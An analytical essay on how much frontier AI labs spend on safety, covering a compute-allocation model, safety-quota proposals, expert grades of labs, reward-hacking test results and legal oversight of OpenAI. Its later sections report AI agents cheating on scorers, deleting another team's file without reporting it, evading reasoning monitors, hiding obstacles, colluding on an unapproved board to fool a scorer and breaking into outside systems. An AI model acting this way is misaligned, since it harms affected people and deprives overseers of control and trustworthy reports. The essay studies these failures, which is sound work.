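A lab that wants more compute for safety has to take it from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares the two obvious sources, customers and capability research. Gan models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, the modeled lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety.

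The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Some of it builds up with every month that a capable model is running, and some comes with each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger in the same proportion:

danger per month = (danger from running models + danger from new advances) × e^(−safety knowledge)

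Adding up the months gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

More safety compute speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns something just from studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

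Doubling the safety share to 10% therefore makes learning only about a fifth faster.

Gan then imagines a regulator who wants the lowest possible risk but limits how much customers can lose. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If customers give up all the extra compute and the shares stay constant, safety's share rises to 14.8% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

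Using the compute early lowers the probability further, to 51%. The lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less from an early cut because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models then.

Whether the lab should take extra safety compute from capability research as well as from customers depends on what customers would gain once that research is over. Slowing research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. But it also delays better models and the day when the lab finishes capability research and can give that compute to customers. If customers could then use more than 63.5% of all the lab's compute, taking the extra safety compute from them does less harm than slowing research. If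 they could use less, the delay does them little harm, and the lab should take compute from capability research too.

That threshold depends on how much compute already goes to capability research. When the share is large, taking a little away causes only a short delay. Gan finds that when more than 64% of compute goes to research, research should be worthwhile no matter how much customers could use later. OpenAI may be very close to this point, since research made up about half to two-thirds of its compute spending in the 2025 figures.

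### What drives Gan's results?

Gan also starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, which the same policy cuts to 14%. The fall from 75% to 51% is larger in percentage points, but the policy roughly halves H in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 when the chance starts at 75% and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it starts at 25%. The starting probability therefore doesn't affect how well safety research works in the model.

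Gan took the 75% from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote "AI 2027". The group guessed that strict safety rules could lower the figure to 40%, but it offered both numbers only as an example and said it was highly uncertain. Gan treats the drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research so that such a pause would produce it. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well and calculates what follows.

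If safety research is only a quarter as productive, nearly the same shift in compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 97.9% to 96.8%. The starting figure is higher because the lab's ordinary safety work protects less in this case. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger instead continues from its final rate and declines only as knowledge grows, the shift lowers the probability from 99.98% to 99.25%.

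When to spend also depends on whether AI speeds up safety research. In Gan's main case, better AI makes capability research ten times faster by the end but doesn't speed up safety research. OpenAI's 2023 plan needed most of its chips at the end, when AI would be doing the alignment research. In the model, safety compute should come early unless safety research becomes more than three times as productive, and the threshold may be much higher. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, saving some compute for later could be right.

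The 11.5% in Gan's model is a choice, so the model doesn't determine how much customers should give up, but it shows what larger sacrifices would achieve. The table assumes that customers could use all of the freed compute afterwards.

| Services customers give up | Lowest probability of catastrophe found | Further fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 51% | 24 |
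| 34.5% | 34% | 17 |
| 69.1% | 21% | 13 |

Returns diminish here too, but slowly. Anyone who accepts these numbers would find it hard to defend stopping at 11.5%, since the next step lowers the risk of catastrophe by 17 points in exchange for about four months of customer services. A lab that rejects the numbers should say which assumptions it disputes, most likely the 75% or the productivity of safety research.

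### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project proposes a law setting minimum shares of a lab's compute for customers and safety research. Once AI can automate all coding, a lab would have to use about 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, though it could give some of the safety compute to nonprofits instead. At most 5% would remain for capability research. Most of the resulting slowdown in AI development would come from the customer minimum, which leaves little compute for training new models. The group would start the safety minimum at about 5% and raise it if it worked, and it recommends trying minimums of 5–20% now.

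OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. A 5% minimum would therefore be $2.5 billion a year, a 20% minimum $10 billion and a 25% minimum $12.5 billion. Even the lowest of these is well above the $0.95 billion in the 5% example for 2025, partly because OpenAI's compute has grown.

The group sees a serious fault in its own proposal, which is that a constant share slows progress mostly while models are still fairly weak. It thinks extra time is most useful near the end, when the risks are greater and smarter AI can help with alignment. Gan's best schedules instead cut capability research mainly at the beginning. They disagree largely about whether safety researchers learn much faster once they have better AI to work with.

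The group's preferred rule would limit risk directly. Outside assessors with access to a lab would estimate the chance that its work leads to an AI takeover, and the government would require the lab to stay below a limit, perhaps 1% a month on average. The lab could advance quickly when it had good evidence of safety but would have to hold back when it caught its models misbehaving. But the assessors would have to estimate the probability of something nobody has observed, under pressure from companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and their estimates would be much less reliable than an auditor's count of chips.

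The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests a rule between the two. If automated research passed a set threshold of danger, companies would get incentives to move compute and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely. This avoids heavy spending before there is a reason for it, but someone has to notice in time that automated research has passed the threshold.

### Buying time

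If good researchers are scarce, a lab can still give the ones it has more time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a great deal from them. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk.

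A lab that fears catastrophe can delay its models when more money for safety would achieve little. Delaying the next model by six months may do more for safety than doubling the alignment team. But a delay helps only if the lab uses the time to work on safety. A lab that stopped training for a year and moved everyone to product work would bear the cost of the delay and learn little from it.

Amodei doesn't estimate how much the risk would fall, so his argument doesn't establish how long a delay would be justified. He also has a commercial interest in the answer. Altman welcomed the proposal, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. That conflict of interest is a good reason not to let Amodei set the pace,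 but it has no bearing on whether alignment researchers need more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes that the law set speed limits and require outside testing.

### Relabelling

Any fixed share gives a company a reason to change what it calls safety. Suppose OpenAI had to spend $6.3 billion and began with $0.95 billion of alignment research. It could also count $1 billion for training from human feedback and $3 billion for monitoring, the illustrative amounts used earlier, and reach $4.95 billion without starting a new project. Research that makes models more accurate could make up the rest. An auditor would find it hard to object, because OpenAI could make a reasonable case for each item.

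The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work, and doubts that a regulator could separate them. It would therefore require labs to publish the code and results of everything they count towards the safety minimum, with a few exceptions. A lab that disguised capability research as safety work would pay for all the compute and then have to share what it learned with its rivals.

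The drawback is that a lab may keep its best models and methods out of the published work to protect its secrets. Researchers would then study systems unlike the ones that matter most. The group would let auditors approve exceptions, and would start with a share so low that wasting all of it would do little harm. It also considers letting labs keep the work private, while auditors check that it is safety research and estimate how much it helps capability.

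Work that advances both safety and capability may be less of a problem than it seems. Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety compute also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research would. With nearly the same shift in compute as before, the probability of catastrophe is 59% instead of 58%. The work still produces all of its safety knowledge, and the faster capability progress does little harm. Relabelled capability research would speed up capabilities without producing that knowledge. An auditor should therefore care more about whether anyone learned something about safety from a project than about whether it also makes models more capable.

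A lab could also meet its quota with safety research that is real but not very useful, such as running the same test on a thousand versions of a model. If the lab had to publish the results, outside researchers could at least tell whether the experiments had been worth running.

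## Do rival labs spend more on safety, and are their models safer?

It is unclear whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind spends more on safety than OpenAI, because OpenAI publishes no figure to compare with theirs. Outside experts rate Anthropic's safety practices somewhat higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI's latest models cheated least in a new public test of AI agents. But the experts gave all three labs poor grades for their plans to prevent a catastrophe, and results from a cheating test are weak evidence about that risk.

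### What do the labs disclose?

By June, Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft of the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering. The prospectus is the obvious place to look for a figure for safety spending, but it doesn't have to list safety research separately. If Anthropic did so voluntarily, readers would still need to know what it counted as safety.

Total research spending is easier to find, but it doesn't show which lab spends more on safety. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, published before the offering, reports that Anthropic was spending almost all of its revenue on research and development, compared with up to 15% at Google. Anthropic's leaders expected the share to fall to 65%. OpenAI's share was 147% in 2025. These percentages depend heavily on each company's revenue. Google's is low because it earns so much from advertising,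 and its accounts cover far more than Google DeepMind.

Some machine-written wikis put safety spending at 1–3% for OpenAI and 5–8% for Anthropic, but these numbers have no traceable source. The OpenAI figure may misreport an estimate by Bengio and colleagues that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety.

Even correct percentages wouldn't show which lab spends more on safety research. A lab that spent 8% of a $10 billion research budget on safety would spend $0.8 billion, while OpenAI would spend $0.95 billion at 5% of its $19 billion budget. The other lab would still be giving safety a higher priority.

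Comparisons of compute, staff and publications have similar problems. A count of papers gives minor and major results equal weight and misses work that a lab keeps private. Outsiders can't use these measures to rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They can spot an extreme case, such as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where the experts discussed below found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

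### How do outside experts grade them?

Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey. Five of the companies answered the survey, including the three compared here. The experts graded each area against an absolute standard, and each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

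| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |

Meta came fourth with a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but the drop means little because its score was 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

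The row on existential safety, the most relevant to OpenAI's warnings, covers each company's strategy for preventing catastrophe, its monitoring and control of its own models, its technical safety research and its support for outside research. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same grade in this row, and panel members called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". Anthropic's overall lead comes mostly from governance, openness and its handling of current harms.

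The overall score is close to a simple average of the six areas, so existential safety and information sharing each seem to count for only about a sixth of it. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. A company could therefore improve its grade a little by cooperating with the institute, without making any model safer. Three of the seven panel members (Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj) also co-wrote the article asking companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They may grade more strictly than other experts would, though this would lower the grades more than it would change the companies' ranking.

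eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so OpenAI's grade doesn't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or the pauses that followed.

One of the panel's recommendations looks good in hindsight. In July, the Future of Life Institute published its advice that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before, rather than after, using it widely. That same month, unreleased OpenAI models broke into other companies' systems. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasized this finding.

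### Which agents cheat least?

Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measures their behaviour directly. On 1 December 2026 it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of 17 safety tests. One of them measures "reward hacking", getting credit for a task by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the job. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times.

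| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

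*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

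The 3.3-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could come from a single scenario. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to explain this way.

Scores also vary widely among models from the same developer, from 8.0% to 62.8% for Google DeepMind and from 4.1% to 14.1% for Anthropic. The scores must depend largely on how a lab trained each model, because its concern about catastrophe can't vary that much from one model to the next.

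The ranking changes on other tests. Gray Swan also measured how often attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding in 2.3% of cases, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

### Can the ranking be trusted?

Gray Swan has a conflict of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board and chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. His startup has thus given its top ranking to the models of a company whose safety he helps govern. OpenAI disclosed his role at Gray Swan when he joined the board. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It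 publishes results for each model and environment but keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which is sensible but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

None of this shows that the results are biased, but a second test would be useful. The closest one ranked the labs differently. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published cheating rates for five older models on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, while Anthropic's two did so in 7.8% and 9.1%. OpenAI may have improved more than Anthropic since then, or its models may behave worse on hacking tasks than on ordinary ones.

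Small changes in wording can also matter more than which lab built the model. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of Gray Swan's top model, that he was testing "your ability" at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed this. When he added a definition requiring the moves to come from its own thinking, it used the program in none of five games. One could call the first result either cheating or a reasonable reading of a vague instruction.

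Clearer instructions don't always stop models from cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, with three versions of the instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest version, but eight models still passed by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to.

### Why can spending and results diverge?

Labs can copy each other's safety methods. Other developers adopted OpenAI and DeepMind's method of training from human feedback without paying for the original research, and labs still publish safety research that their rivals can use. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's alignment blog published a study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, on how to measure whether a model is merely seeking reward, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind can also read. A lab that spends little may therefore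 have well-behaved models, and some of the benefit of OpenAI's safety spending goes to its rivals' customers.

Low cheating also helps sell products, because a company that pays an agent to fix its software wants working software, not a disabled test. OpenAI would have good reason to reduce cheating even if it weren't concerned about existential risk, so its low score is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice for safety. Kolter told TechCrunch that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety as well as ability. This could work well for faults that customers notice, but it would do less for research on aligning future systems, because that research may not improve any current model's score.

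An agent may also have a low cheating rate because it refuses tasks or gives up on them. OpenAI's guidance on third-party tests lists refusals among the things that can distort a result. A cheating rate is therefore most informative alongside the share of tasks the agent completed honestly.

### What does a cheating rate show about catastrophe?

Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that a model that cheats when little is at stake may behave worse when more is. In research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. If this holds generally, training that prevents small cheats removes one way a model could become dangerous, and Grok 4.7's 50.9% is a bad sign.

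A model that doesn't cheat in tests isn't necessarily honest. Højmark and colleagues recall a system that developers rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and nobody could tell the difference until the coin moved. A model could likewise avoid cheating because it is honest, or because it expects its developers to be watching. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of knowing when it is in a test, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes Astra's score harder to interpret, even though it is the best.

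It is not more honest in every respect either. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", a model's failure to report what prevented it from doing its work. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file.

Agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The July attack also involved a group. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the scorer of a hacking test. Testing agents alone would not have revealed how they behaved together.

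A catastrophe might also need only one very rare failure. Even 1,000 test runs would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing something a model does once in a million runs. And the damage depends on what the model can do as well as how often it misbehaves:

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of misbehaving × harm per case

If a new model misbehaves a fifth as often as the old one but can do ten times as much harm, the expected harm doubles. GPT-6.2 Astra is very capable. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), testers switched off its safeguards against hacking and had it attack a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses. This was the hardest such test AISI had built, and both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke in. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best-behaved model, is therefore also one of the most dangerous if it misbehaves or someone steals it.

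### Does a better or worse rival change the judgement on OpenAI?

The lab that spends the most on safety may still spend too little. OpenAI's D+ for existential safety would be just as poor if Anthropic had received an F. Comparing labs is more useful for testing OpenAI's excuses than for judging whether it does enough.

Anthropic is evidence against the excuse that competition leaves no room for more caution. It gets better grades from the panel than OpenAI does, and its revenue has grown faster. But this is a single case, and Anthropic may have grown for reasons unrelated to safety. It also tied with OpenAI on existential safety, so its success doesn't show that a lab could afford the much larger effort the panel wanted.

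OpenAI's caution reduces the risk of catastrophe even when its rivals are reckless, so their recklessness is also no excuse for carelessness. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, and OpenAI can lower this to 12.0% by halving its own risk. If each rival's risk is 20% instead, the same effort lowers the total from 39.2% to 37.6%. In this example, the rivals' higher risk makes OpenAI's caution about 30% less valuable.

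OpenAI's closest competitors are Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose overall scores are within 0.4 points of its own. On the panel's grades, any business OpenAI lost to Anthropic would, if anything, go to a slightly more careful lab. OpenAI could reply that slowing down might increase the risk from rivals by letting a less careful company take the lead. That objection would be serious if xAI were the main alternative.

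## Who can hold OpenAI to its mission?

The OpenAI Foundation's board has the most power to hold OpenAI to its mission, because it can replace the directors who oversee the company's budget. Attorneys general, regulators and large shareholders can take OpenAI to court or fine it, mostly after something has gone wrong. No law or agreement sets a minimum for safety spending.

### The Foundation's board

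The Foundation holds Class N shares in OpenAI Group, which give its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and the right to remove them. If the directors refused to spend more on alignment, the Foundation could replace them with others who would. But a board needs more than legal power to confront the company's leaders. In November 2023, the old nonprofit board fired Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

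The Foundation's current board is unlikely to try to hold the company to its mission, because nine of its eleven members also sit on the company's board and would be overruling themselves. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics, notes that Paul Christiano's appointment in September raised the number of directors who serve only the Foundation to two, the minimum OpenAI had agreed to.

The other is Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had delayed other models by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony in its review of OpenAI's compliance.

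Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. The two delays described in the testimony are evidence of some influence. But OpenAI hasn't said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped something dangerous or only asked for a little more testing.

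Halting a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models were unreleased. The committee's wider power to require safeguards may extend to training and testing, but it can use that power only if someone tells it about a problem. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had informed the committee.

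The committee's few members are part-time directors, and in September there was no public sign that they had any staff of their own. They can question a release, but they can hardly check how a company that spends about $255 million a day divides its compute. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

### What a public benefit corporation's directors owe

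Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Directors who are well informed and have no personal stake in a decision meet this duty unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. A board would probably pass this test whether it gave safety 1% of the research budget or a third.

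Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion, so 2% is worth about $17 billion. If OpenAI's shares trade on a stock exchange, the threshold becomes 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. A small investment fund could then bring a suit that only OpenAI's largest investors can bring today. But most unhappy shareholders want a company to earn more. Users and other members of the public still could not sue under this rule.

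Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation only to send its shareholders a statement every two years, though Ebrahim writes that it must report every year to shareholders and the public. OpenAI must publish a report every year under its agreement with California. Enforcement has also been weak. A summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, a post written before the restructuring, notes that no Delaware public benefit corporation had ever been held liable for failing to serve its public mission.

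OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety than the general law imposes. In safety and security matters, the company's certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. If the size of the alignment budget is a safety matter, the directors can't refuse another $1 billion on the grounds that it would reduce profits.

They could still refuse it by arguing that the money would help humanity more if it made ChatGPT cheaper, since the mission includes spreading benefits as well as avoiding harm. OpenAI also hasn't published how it interprets "safety and security". It may apply the rule to decisions about releasing a dangerous model but not to the annual budget, where most of the trade-offs occur.

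### The attorneys general's terms

A charity has no owners who can object when its directors neglect its purpose, so state attorneys general hold the directors to it. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, both attached conditions to the restructuring of October 2025, and their terms are very similar. The table uses the clause numbers in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

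| Clauses | What OpenAI agreed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 7 | The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The company needs its written approval to change the mission or sell material assets. | The Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares that carry these powers. |
| 3, 4 | The company has the same mission as the Foundation, and publishes the Charter as its principles for carrying it out. | No clause explains when OpenAI would have to assist a rival, as the Charter promises. |
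| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security. | The terms do not define safety and security. |
| 9–11 | The safety committee has an "effective approval right" over safety matters and can halt releases. Its chair can attend all the company's board meetings. | The approval right is in a separate contract that OpenAI has not published. |
| 13 | The company gives the Foundation the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. | There is no minimum amount. |
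| 14 | Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board. | Two directors are a small minority. |
| 17, 18 | The company publishes a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. Its senior staff meet California's lawyers quarterly. | The report does not have to include any particular figures. |
| 19 | The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission. | This gives California time to object, but no veto. |
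| 24 | The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes. | The agreement gives members of the public no right to sue under it. |

None of the clauses sets a level of safety spending, whether in money, compute or staff. Clause 13 comes closest. It covers what the Foundation reasonably needs to pursue its mission, and if the company and the Foundation disagree about those needs, the Foundation's board decides. The board could use the clause to get the safety committee a dozen full-time investigators and enough compute to repeat the company's tests, and to get models for the Foundation's own work without buying tokens. But because the clause covers the Foundation's needs, it would be hard to argue that it lets the board set the budget of the company's own alignment researchers.

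Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with clause 13 because the Foundation seemed to have no staff for overseeing the company. It gave the same rating for clause 8 because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack cast doubt on the company's priorities. The second rating is harder to support. People who care only about the mission can still make a bad decision about safety, so the attack doesn't establish that directors put profits first. Proving that would probably require meeting minutes or emails in which they weighed a safeguard against its effect on earnings.

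OpenAI's compliance with clause 14 is much easier to check, because the clause includes a number and a deadline. OpenAI complied about six weeks early. The first yearly report was not due until late October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain finished its review in September.

Bonta could go further than the agreement does. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked him to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Ending the agreement requires both parties' written consent, but it depended on OpenAI having told California the truth, and Bonta reserved all his rights.

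### California's lawsuit

When Bonta sued on 16 November 2026, he relied on other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control and constant oversight. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing.

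OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar break-ins, so OpenAI may have a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but that is no defence if its own assurances were false.

Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents is one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which OpenAI spends in little more than a minute. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person who received a misleading statement, and by that count a million recipients would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant.

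An injunction could affect the budget more than the fines would. A court could order OpenAI to monitor every test or to keep certain models off the internet, regardless of cost. It could not easily order the company to do more research on aligning superintelligence, because a judge would have trouble defining compliance.

Other states have acted too. In June the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI, the Foundation and Altman under Florida's law on deceptive practices, and wants Altman held personally liable. Fifteen states have demanded information about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. These actions concern harm and deception, so a company that spent very little on alignment would face little risk from them if it was honest about its spending and had no accidents.

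### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce the mission directly. He argued that his early donations had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use its assets for the public purpose he gave the money for. He said its leaders had broken that trust by building a business that enriched insiders. American law mostly leaves such claims to attorneys general, because otherwise every disappointed donor could sue. To sue, a donor generally needs some special interest in how the charity uses the gift.

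The trial, held in a federal court in California in spring 2026, revealed more about OpenAI's governance than any regulator had. Besides Kolter's and Taylor's testimony, it produced evidence about the directors' own financial interests. Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. One is the chip company Cerebras, in which Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo also own shares. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California.

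The scorecard calls this a pattern of self-dealing. A director's stake does not prove that OpenAI overpaid, and a company short of chips has good reasons to buy from several suppliers. But the contract is larger than OpenAI's research budget for 2025, and directors who profit from the supplier are badly placed to ask whether some of the money should go to safety instead.

The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not prevent an attorney general from bringing a case about OpenAI's charitable purpose, since a state sues on the public's behalf and does not need to have donated. It also does not establish that OpenAI spends its money in line with the mission, because a donor can lose for suing too late, or because his gifts never created a trust, without the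 court deciding whether the charity kept to its purpose.

### What OpenAI has to disclose

The Foundation files a public tax return every year, which its officers sign under penalty of perjury. The return lists the Foundation's assets, grants and pay for its leaders. The IRS could withdraw the Foundation's tax exemption if it strayed from the mission stated on the form, but that would be an extreme penalty for neglecting safety. The return doesn't break down the company's research spending, and the details for 2025 came out only in December 2026.

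California's frontier AI transparency law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers such as OpenAI to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks from their models, how they manage those risks, or whether they follow their framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

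A false claim about safety spending could break this rule, because a company's spending is part of how it manages risk. But the law does not require OpenAI to make any claim about its safety spending. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than OpenAI's average costs for six minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and with European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, it is weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, and it covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. The new framework omits the promise to stop and applies largely to models used outside the company.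 OpenAI would therefore risk a fine for breaking the weaker framework, while the stronger one remains mostly voluntary. It could still be fined for lying about whether it follows the stronger one.

OpenAI later wrote to California's governor in favour of adding shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The audits would check OpenAI's safeguards, but they would cover its spending only if the state wrote the rule to include it.

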